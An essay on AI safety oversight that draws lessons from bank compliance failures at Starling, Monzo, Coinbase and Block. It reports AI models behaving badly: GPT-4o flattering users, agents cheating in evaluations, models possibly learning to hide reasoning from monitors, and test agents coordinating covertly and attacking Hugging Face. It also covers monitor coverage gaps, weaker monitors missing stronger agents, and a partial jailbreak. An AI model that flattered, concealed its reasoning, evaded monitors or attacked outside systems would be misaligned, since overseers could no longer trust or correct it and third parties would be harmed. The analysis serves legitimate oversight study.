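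Outsiders can use revenue growth to estimate how fast some of this work grows. Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about 13% a month. If misuse flags rose at the same rate, the review team's output would have to double about every five and a half months. Flags may have risen more slowly, since better software raises fewer false alarms and business customers may break the rules less often per dollar they spend than individuals.

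Agent logs are growing in number and length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 21% a month. Horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. A log of 27 hours' work takes longer to check than a log of one hour's, though probably not 27 times as long.

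The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Benchmarks may exaggerate what agents do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If benchmarks do exaggerate, the logs that companies have to read are lengthening more slowly than METR's curve suggests.

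AI developers do not publish the figures on review work that NYDFS obtained from Block and Coinbase: how many flagged cases arrive each day, how many people review them, how many cases are waiting and for how long, and what share of decisions fail a second review. They also do not routinely publish how many days testers had with the final version of a model before its release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these companies has a backlog or how large it is.

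Banks also keep such figures private, and Block's became public because examiners could demand its records. AI evaluators mostly depend on permission. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help rival developers. That is a fair reason to protect research methods, but it would be a weaker reason to hide the length of a misuse queue, which would help a competitor very little, although it might encourage an attacker.

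### Testing against a launch date

When a bank gets more alerts than its staff can review, the backlog grows, and anyone with access to the system can measure it. Pre-release testing leaves no such backlog to report, because a developer that has too many tests to finish and keeps its launch date will shorten some and skip others.

The work per test is also rising. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so longer tasks take more work to build. One round of human attempts at ten one-hour tasks takes ten hours of skilled work, while ten 27-hour tasks take 270. In March, soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) described the strain in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. The model was succeeding at nearly everything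 in METR's test suite, and the human times for many of the longest tasks were only guesses.

Cotra thought colleagues might struggle through the end of the year to write software tasks that were hard enough. By November they had partly caught up by releasing an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But between March and November, Anthropic alone released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

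Companies rely on such tests when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that these tests help determine whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to use, and that good ones "are hard to build".

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism is one departing employee's judgment, though from someone whose own work had to be finished for each launch. Robinson also objected more generally to OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then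 improving its guardrails, saying that it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson added that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

Short tests can also end before they give a clear result. The UK AI Security Institute made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief test of Fable 5, and more time might have shown whether that progress would lead to a working method.

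One remedy is a legally required minimum period of safety testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer would have to file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before its own staff could use that version for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to surface, such as those involving many agents working together or long-running tasks. An auditor could waive the wait for a specific emergency.

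A fixed testing period would prevent the launch schedule from eliminating testing. But it sets only the number of days, and five testers do half as much work in ten days as ten testers do. Unless its staff and test tasks also grew, a developer could meet the rule while its testing fell further behind its models.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing capacity. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with them in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI also published the principles it wants assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That protects users from attackers who read the findings,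 but it also means the public learns of a weakness later than the company does.

### Having AI do the reviewing

AI developers could respond to this problem by having models review the logs and flags. They can run more copies of a reviewing model within hours, whereas Coinbase took months to assemble its contractors and still trained them badly.

There is evidence that AI review works. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the OpenAI model before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and it expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

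The gain can be large even where people still make the final decisions. Suppose an AI reviewer settles 95% of cases and passes the rest to people, which cuts the human workload to a twentieth. The workload would return to its old level in about five years if cases grew by 5% a month, an ordinary rate for a business, but in less than 16 months if they doubled every 3.6 months, the speed of METR's curve. It would take longer in both cases if the reviewer kept improving and passed on a smaller share.

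Whether an automated reviewer keeps improving enough depends on what it is reviewing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model watched an agent's actions and flagged whether the agent was pursuing a second task alongside the one METR had set. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the watching model was relative to the agent. A developer's newest model is usually its strongest, so any other model the developer assigns to watch it is likely to be weaker.

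AI reviewers also do worse on questions of judgment. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many misuse cases and agent logs require similar judgment, because the reviewer has to decide what a user or an agent was trying to do. AI can probably take over the flags with clear answers, which would leave people with fewer but harder cases.

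People would still have to check the AI reviewer, much as auditors checked Coinbase's contractors, but that job need not grow with the amount of work reviewed. The sample of 186 alerts was enough to discredit one contractor's work on some 11,000, and it would have been nearly as informative about a million, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on sample size. But a sample that small would usually miss rare mistakes. If one cleared log in 10,000 hid something dangerous, a random sample of 186 would have less than a 2% chance of including such a log.

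## Controls that ran for years without being tested

A fault that stops alerts from arriving is much harder to notice than a backlog of alerts, because an empty queue could also mean that the bank has no criminal customers. From July 2017 to January 2023, Starling's software for detecting people under sanctions compared the bank's customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British government's list. Starling never tested whether the software's settings worked during that time.

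### How a control can run and still cover almost nothing

An automated check selects records to compare, raises an alert when two match, and sends the alert to a reviewer. If the selection step leaves out most of the records, the later steps can still work perfectly on the rest.

The share of cases a control catches is the share it checks multiplied by the share of those it recognises. Even if Starling's software had recognised every listed person it checked for, it would have caught 39 in 3,088, or 1.3%. An engineer who tested it with the misspelt name of a listed British resident might have seen an alert and concluded that it worked.

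Banks can't easily judge such a control by how many listed people it catches, because real matches are rare. Starling identified at least one listed person who had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023, when it had millions of customers. False alarms are a better guide. A large bank often has innocent customers whose details resemble those of someone on the list, so a steady flow of false alarms suggests that the software is comparing customers with the list.

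Managers who don't know how many alerts to expect can easily take a lack of alerts as a sign of safety, especially if they already think the danger is small. Starling had rated its sanctions risk as low without considering payments from crypto platforms or its multi-currency accounts, and the lack of alerts from its screening system gave nobody a reason to revisit that rating.

### Starling's sanctions screening

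The faulty setting dated from 20 July 2017, and Starling had about 43,000 customers that year. It limited the check to people on the sanctions list who were UK citizens or residents. That excluded nearly everyone on the list, since most people under British sanctions are foreigners living abroad.

The FCA noticed part of the problem in its 2021 review of challenger banks. Starling's policy was to screen against British, European Union, United Nations and American lists, but the bank checked only for people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk that a listed person might move to Britain without the authorities knowing. In March 2021 the FCA told it to bring its policy into line with its practice and to consider screening against more than the British list.

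In 2021 the narrow screening looked deliberate, but in 2023 Starling called it a misconfiguration. Both accounts could be true if managers had accepted a narrower check without knowing how narrow it was. They could have found out by counting the names the software used, but the FCA mentions no such count before 2023.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the regulator wrote to thousands of firms, including Starling, to remind them of their screening duties and ask them to make sure senior managers oversaw the testing of their systems. Britain soon added many Russians to its sanctions list, and Starling's setting would have left out any without UK citizenship or residency.

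Starling's second line did not examine the whole screening process until January 2023, after the bank discovered that it was breaking its restriction on high-risk customers. On 30 January the reviewers found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. They traced this to the 2017 setting, a fault that the bank had missed for five and a half years. Starling corrected and tested the setting by 10 February, then rescreened all 3.5 million active customers over the next two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts.

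The review also found that Starling screened its customers only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was small. A customer added to the list the day after a run could keep using the account for almost two weeks, and the average delay would be about a week. A freeze can't recover money that leaves in that time. Starling screened new customers only after they had joined.

Starling did not screen all its cross-border payments, and for those it did screen, it used a tool designed for checking customers. It later rescreened nearly four million payments made since May 2017, which produced 795,712 alerts, about 20 for every 100 payments. It found and reported a number of potential sanctions breaches.

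The bank had no method for testing its screening, no record that anyone had tested it, and no figures on how many alerts it raised. An outside consultancy pointed out in 2021 that the second line was not checking the screening often enough. The second line did not review it until early 2023, and internal audit did not do so until the third quarter of that year. The written procedure was too general to explain what a screening alert was or how to handle one.

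### The number that would have exposed the fault

The rescreening gives a rough figure for how many alerts Starling should have expected. Dividing 48,000 alerts by 3.5 million customers gives about 1.4 alerts per 100 customers. If each customer has the same independent chance of raising an alert, the chance that a working system raises none falls quickly as the number of customers grows:

| Customers screened | Alerts expected | Chance of no alerts |
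|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 300 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 14 | About 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1,400 | Practically zero |

Starling probably screened far more than 100,000 new customers in the seven silent months. The FCA does not give the number for those months, but Starling gained about 3.5 million customers in roughly six years, or nearly 600,000 a year.

The calculation also assumes that new customers raise alerts at the same rate as existing ones, that the list and the matching rules stay the same, and that each alert concerns a different customer. None of these is exactly true, since one customer with a common name can match several listed people, and the list was probably shorter in earlier years. But the result hardly depends on these assumptions. If the true rate were a tenth as high, 100,000 customers should still have raised about 140 alerts, and the chance of none would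 be negligible.

A second calculation shows why it is not enough to check whether there were any alerts. If every listed name attracts about the same number of false matches, the 39 names would have produced about 17 alerts per 100,000 customers. A bank that received 17 alerts might have been satisfied, though it should have received 1,400.

By that reasoning, seven months with no alerts would be surprising even with the faulty setting. The 39 names may have been unusual, or the software may have raised few alerts on people it had already checked. The FCA attributes the lack of alerts to the setting but does not explain why it dates the lack of alerts from July 2022 and the setting from 2017.

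Starling could have estimated the rate of 1.4 per 100 in advance by running a random sample of 1,000 customers against the full list with a different tool. A simpler test is to create a fictional customer with the name and birth date of a listed foreigner and see whether an alert appears. That would have exposed the 2017 setting on the day Starling introduced it. Counting alerts is still useful, because a setting can go wrong between tests. Starling's repairs included regular tests, figures on alert volumes, daily screening and outside testing.

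Counting alerts reveals large failures much better than small ones. With 1,400 expected alerts, chance alone often moves the total by about 40 in either direction, and the number of new customers varies too. A fault that lost 5% of the alerts would be hard to tell from an ordinary quiet month.

### Coinbase Europe and the alerts that kept coming

Coinbase's Dublin subsidiary had a partial fault of this kind. Coinbase Inc., an American sister company, monitored the subsidiary's transactions using 21 rules. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), five of the rules checked for direct or indirect links to blockchain addresses that Coinbase had listed as high-risk. Three configuration errors dating from October 2020 made the software miss some of those links.

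The other 16 rules worked as designed, so alerts kept arriving. Irish anti-money laundering law began to apply to the firm in April 2021. From then until April 2022, the errors affected 30.4 million transactions, 31% of the firm's total, with a combined value of about €176bn.

Coinbase blamed three "coding errors" and said it fixed them within two to three weeks of detecting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). Banking Dive reported that, as an example, Coinbase said the program overlooked wallet addresses containing special characters such as "&".

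The regulator calls the errors configuration issues, but its dates support the company's claim about how quickly it fixed them. Coinbase Inc. found the first error on 24 August 2021 and fixed it by 8 September. It learned of the other two on 8 April 2022, during an outside firm's review of the system, and fixed them by 29 April.

Those repairs applied only to new transactions, so Coinbase still had to recheck everything the software had missed. The first error had been in the system for about 10 months when Coinbase found it, and the others for about 17. Coinbase had run the missed transactions through the rules again by August 2022, later than planned because the group had decided to deal with other regulatory problems first. That left 184,790 transactions for people to review. They started in May 2023 and did not finish until March 2025, when some of the suspicious transactions were more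 than three years old.

The reviewers' work led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, worth just over €13m in total. That is less than 0.01% of the €176bn, so the harm was probably much smaller than the headline figure suggests, although some reports involved suspected child abuse material and ransomware. The Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any of the transactions had led to a criminal offence.

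Coinbase's rapid growth may have helped to hide the fault. The software failed to flag about 15,000 transactions a month for review, but the company already had more alerts than it could handle, and a rising total could easily hide a drop in alerts from five rules. A better check would have compared each rule's alerts with the number of transactions that rule screened.

The backlog also gave people an innocent explanation for delays. When Coinbase Europe applied for registration in 2022, it told the regulator about the backlog but did not yet know of the fault. Some senior managers knew of the fault by May 2023, but the company told its board and regulator only about a backlog until that autumn. The Central Bank of Ireland considered the two problems materially different because a backlog delays the review of alerts, while the fault stopped alerts from being raised.

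The High Court in Dublin has since confirmed the sanctions, including a €21.5m fine, which the Central Bank of Ireland had reduced by 30% because the company settled.

### Block's thresholds

Block's software for checking Bitcoin payments worked as configured, but the settings Block chose were weak. Block used information from two vendors about wallets, the addresses that hold Bitcoin, with links to terrorism. Such services estimate a wallet's exposure, which is roughly the share of its funds that they can trace to wallets connected with terrorists. With one of the vendors, Block's system raised an alert only if the receiving wallet's exposure was above 1% and blocked the payment automatically only if it was above 10%, according to NYDFS.

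Under those settings, a wallet that had received $1m would not raise an alert if $9,000 of it came from terrorist wallets. If $90,000 did, the wallet would raise an alert, but the payment would still go through. Block's investigations started an average of 70 days after the alert, and Bitcoin payments are irreversible, so by then the money would be gone.

Block may have had reasons for setting its thresholds above zero. Tracing is imprecise, and small traces of criminal money can pass through many innocent wallets, so a zero threshold might have raised many false alarms at a company that already had a long backlog. NYDFS objected that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to support its thresholds. Block could have produced one by having investigators trace a sample of payments just below the 1% line and count how many led to terrorists.

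A test like the fictional customer would not have exposed this weakness, because a payment to a wallet with 2% exposure would have raised an alert, as Block intended. To find the problem, someone had to ask why the alert threshold was 1%. NYDFS made a similar criticism of Block's risk ratings. Block rated payments with exposure to mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from, as medium risk, but the regulator thought they were plainly high risk.

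### Changes to Grok's instructions

AI developers also change settings that affect every user at once. One of the most important is the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. An employee can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing a few lines of this prompt, without retraining the model. In 2025, xAI had at least three public failures with the instructions for its chatbot Grok.

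In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

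In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and explained that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had reactivated outdated instructions for 16 hours. One of these was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI removed the old code.

The measures xAI announced in May dealt mainly with who could change the instructions, but the July failure came from what a change did once it was live. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. A reviewer who read only the new code might well have approved it, because the harmful instructions were in the old code. xAI would have had a better chance of catching the problem if it had run a fixed set of posts, including extremist ones, through the updated chatbot before release and compared its answers with the previous version's. It ran such experiments only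 after the failure, to find out which instructions were responsible.

These failures lasted hours rather than years, as Starling's did, mostly because Grok answers in public and its users could see that something was wrong. Nobody outside Starling could see which names its software was using. Outsiders can't see most of an AI company's safeguards either, so its own staff or people it invites in have to find the faults.

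### Errors in training and gaps in monitoring

Two developers have disclosed a less visible kind of fault, which affects how they monitor their models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. This method depends on the model having no incentive to make its reasoning look good, so developers try to keep the reasoning hidden from the process that scores the model during training. If that process has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them.

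In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in documents published with Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of training episodes. The error had also affected earlier models. OpenAI has also reported accidentally scoring some of its models' reasoning, and its investigation found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative.

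That finding is reassuring but hard to make conclusive, because a model that had learned to hide a bad intention would produce the same clean record as a model that had none. Similarly, Starling's lack of screening alerts looked the same as that of a bank with no sanctioned customers. Developers can better guard against this by testing the separation itself, for example with an automatic check in every training run that the scoring code cannot read the reasoning.

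A monitor can also fall short because it does not yet cover everything it should. In July 2026, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began a three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that the system did not cover some training runs when the review began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The reviewers estimated that the system could monitor 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Even an error-free monitor would have missed the rest. OpenAI let outsiders measure its coverage, which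 was far higher than Starling's 1.3%.

AI developers can use expected counts too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards sent fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. If the usual share were 3%, an hour with 1,000 sessions and none sent to the weaker model would almost certainly mean a fault. A gradual decline would be harder to interpret, since it could also mean the classifiers were raising fewer false alarms or attackers had learned to avoid them.

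Planted cases help to separate these explanations, and OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. But a bank can take its planted names from an official list, and if its software finds all 3,088, the bank knows the software covers the whole list. An AI developer has to imagine the misbehaviour it is testing for, so a monitor can pass every test and still miss a kind that nobody thought to simulate.

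## Who heard the warnings and who could act on them

The FCA questioned Starling's narrow screening in 2021, but Starling did not trace the fault until January 2023. Monzo's main weakness was that it did not ask customers why they wanted an account. Its staff, by contrast, saw this early and wrote about it repeatedly, but Monzo still was not asking when the FCA intervened in August 2020.

### Monzo's reports

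The FCA's notice on Monzo makes it possible to follow this one criticism through the bank for more than two years.

| When | Who warned | The warning |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | FCA supervisors | They saw "limited evidence" that Monzo tried to understand what its customers wanted accounts for |
| December 2018 | Compliance staff | This knowledge would become "increasingly important" as Monzo added products |
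| 2019 | Staff acting as money laundering reporting officer | It was a "particular concern" that Monzo did not ask how customers would use their accounts |
| 2019 | Compliance staff | Monzo's approach was a "regulatory breach" |
| Early 2020 | Second line of defence | Monzo had accepted too many customers it knew too little about |

Monzo answered the FCA's letter in January 2018. By its own account, it had shared this first warning with its board and was taking appropriate action. It also said it would revisit the balance between the information it collected at sign-up and what it learned later. But it disputed some of the criticism. Supervisors had seen evidence that customers could make payments before the bank finished checking them, and Monzo replied that it checked everyone first. It also cited its search for adverse press reports on every customer as proof that it checked for more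 than political exposure. At times over the next two and a half years, staff read those reports only if something else had raised a concern.

The later warnings came from inside the bank and became harder to dismiss. In 2018 the compliance staff wrote that asking about customers' occupations and plans "could help" Monzo to rate their risk. Managers can reasonably weigh a suggestion like that against the sign-ups they would lose. In 2019 the compliance staff reported a breach of the law, which leaves managers much less room for such trade-offs, but Monzo still did not change its questions.

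The internal review early in the period had found, with caveats, that Monzo knew enough about its customers. Managers could rely on that review over the several critical ones, and doing so would also allow faster growth.

From October 2018 to April 2020, Monzo also had no permanent money laundering reporting officer, the person responsible for a bank's defences against money laundering. Other senior staff covered the duties, and the warnings continued. The gap may still have weakened the follow-up, since a stand-in with another job has less time and standing to press an unpopular point, but the FCA does not say what effect it had. The outside firm that reviewed Monzo's monitoring in late 2019 found that it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring and whom they reported to, that the managers had limited experience in the industry, and that the compliance team had not independently reviewed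 the monitoring that year.

In March 2020, Monzo's board approved joining the CIFAS fraud database and noted that the company had known since 2018 that it would "significantly benefit" from doing so. The checks started in July, as part of new sign-up controls that followed concerns the FCA had raised in June. The FCA's pressure seems to have led within weeks to a change that 18 months of internal reports had not produced. However, Monzo's interim arrangements had ended in April, so that pressure may not have been the only cause.

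### Starling's audit

In November 2018, Starling's internal auditors (the third line) warned of several significant gaps in the bank's defences against financial crime, though they also found some good practice. They recommended closing the gaps within a year where practical. In March 2021, the FCA wrote that it was concerned Starling had failed to convey these issues adequately to its board or to the regulator.

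The auditors had done their part, but directors can hold managers to a date only if they know about it. "Failed to adequately convey" is weaker than "concealed", so the board may have received a summary that left out how serious the gaps were. The FCA does not say at what stage the message was weakened.

Consultants found a different weakness in 2023, when they examined how Starling had broken the restriction on high-risk customers, which many of the staff concerned had not been told about. They concluded that senior managers as a whole lacked the skills and experience to carry out the restriction. Several of those managers had different ideas about who was responsible for it, so no one had enough authority to see it through. Committees received different figures from one another, some of them about how to get the restriction reduced or removed, so the board had little to question. The financial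 crime team was short of staff, and internal audit did not robustly challenge the other two lines of defence. The consultants did note that Starling was in the middle of a programme to build up its defences against financial crime.

A Monzo manager who wanted to act on the warnings would only have had to read them, whereas a Starling director would first have had to find out that there was a problem and then who was in charge of it.

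### What gives a risk function authority

Whether anyone acts on a warning depends first on who receives it. If a compliance officer reports to the head of product, the person with the most to lose from a slower launch can overrule the officer without anyone else hearing about it. An officer who reports to the chief executive and can also go straight to the board may still be overruled, but the board will know about the disagreement. Coinbase Europe's senior managers knew about its monitoring fault for months before they told the board.

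The function also needs a budget, because an understaffed team finds fewer faults and has weaker evidence for those it finds. Monzo expanded its financial crime and compliance teams significantly between August 2020 and April 2021, after the FCA intervened.

The power to block a launch matters more than either, because it decides what happens when nobody answers a warning. At Monzo, sign-ups continued while a report went unanswered, so managers lost nothing by delaying. If the compliance staff could have stopped the bank from opening business accounts until it asked about their purpose, delay would have slowed growth, and managers would have had a reason to reply quickly. But a cautious officer who loses nothing by saying no may block too much. A firm can limit that by letting the chief executive overrule a block in writing, with a copy to the board.

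Outside testing helps an officer who has no such power, because managers find it harder to dismiss an independent result as one colleague's opinion. But testing is not enough by itself. The firm that Monzo hired in late 2019 found a wide range of faults, and the skilled person was still finding serious ones a year later.

### Whether strong risk functions help

Nearly every bank has three lines of defence on paper, so having them does not distinguish good banks from bad ones. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96% of the financial institutions had adopted the model. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none.

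The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. Schuett describes a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited business units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, though they may have felt safer simply because they had just been audited. Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud.

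Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, avoided the problem of universal adoption by measuring how much power the risk function had. They scored large American banks on measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

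This supports the idea that seniority and access to the board matter, but it does not prove that they caused the better results. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully, and the bank would then do well in a crisis whatever the officer did. The study is also about financial losses, which a bank bears itself. When a bank lets in money launderers, most of the harm falls on other people, so its managers have less reason to listen to the officer who warns them. Much of the harm from a misused AI model also falls on outsiders.

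### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of a warning that it had heard and set aside.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its researchers were already working on related questions such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back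 the update because of the testers' impressions, and it launched because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was less independent of the fault than it seemed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its user trials also relied on such ratings and on which of two answers people preferred, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in them. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval, and it counted for less because nobody could quantify it.

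OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Monzo had still not acted on the main criticism in the FCA's letter more than two and a half years after receiving it. Much of the difference in speed is technical, because OpenAI could switch back to a stored model, while Monzo had to ask existing customers new questions. OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users, who exposed the problem immediately.

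OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and flattery as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. These changes would give testers much more influence than they had in April. But OpenAI did not say who decides when a tester's impression is strong enough to stop a launch. Unless someone has that job, a tester who is uneasy about the next model still has to persuade whoever is in charge of it.

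### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leaders, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Later that year Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee, with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

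Kolter would not say in an interview with Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. In 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. This testimony is the best evidence that the committee can delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, quotes it in a review of how the new arrangements are working.

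In the same review, the campaign found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit meant to oversee the company also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The nonprofit had not yet appointed a chief executive or the second independent director required by its agreement with state attorneys general. Two new directors ran businesses that were prominent OpenAI customers. Directors in this position can stop a launch if someone tells them about a problem, but like Starling's board, they have few ways to find one themselves.

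Events in the summer of 2026 show how much depends on what happens below board level. According to the review, OpenAI staff noticed in May that AI agents in separate test environments were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible.

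Several people knew parts of this warning, and the staff who saw it in June apparently could have recommended a halt. As far as is publicly known, no one had to explain to the board why the tests were continuing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier faults. OpenAI did later pause some training and testing of its next model, Astra, before restarting its largest training run on 28 August. It also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

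The version of its safety framework that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 left the final judgment on a model's safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. Unlike Starling, Anthropic gave a named officer a role in the decision, but that officer works for the chief executive. Anthropic has since dropped a pledge to halt development if it cannot control its models' risks, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), so an officer who wants to stop a model has one less written commitment to cite. However, Anthropic's leaders did hold Mythos Preview back from general release in spring 2026, giving up some sales.

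Few developers describe anything like a bank's risk function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on how they govern risk. The median score was 20%, and Anthropic scored highest at 49%. None had a central function to coordinate its work on risk. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risk. These scores measure what companies have published, and some may do more than that. Others may do less. xAI had one of the highest scores on risk culture, 50%, in the year of Grok's three public failures.

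### The people who left

Senior safety staff have left OpenAI often enough to raise the same question as Monzo's empty post. Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The post responsible for catastrophic risks has changed hands several times. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Aleksander Mądry, who once held the post, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. According to Not For Private Gain, the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

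Turnover is weak evidence on its own, because AI researchers change jobs easily and a company can fill a post quickly. Turnover matters most when a replacement has to rebuild the trust and knowledge that let their predecessor win arguments.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was one of two departures that drew wide attention that autumn. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he gave up equity to leave and told her that under pressure to race "you have to cut corners". Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than in a risk function, so his departure did not leave a safety post empty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the companies'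 safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

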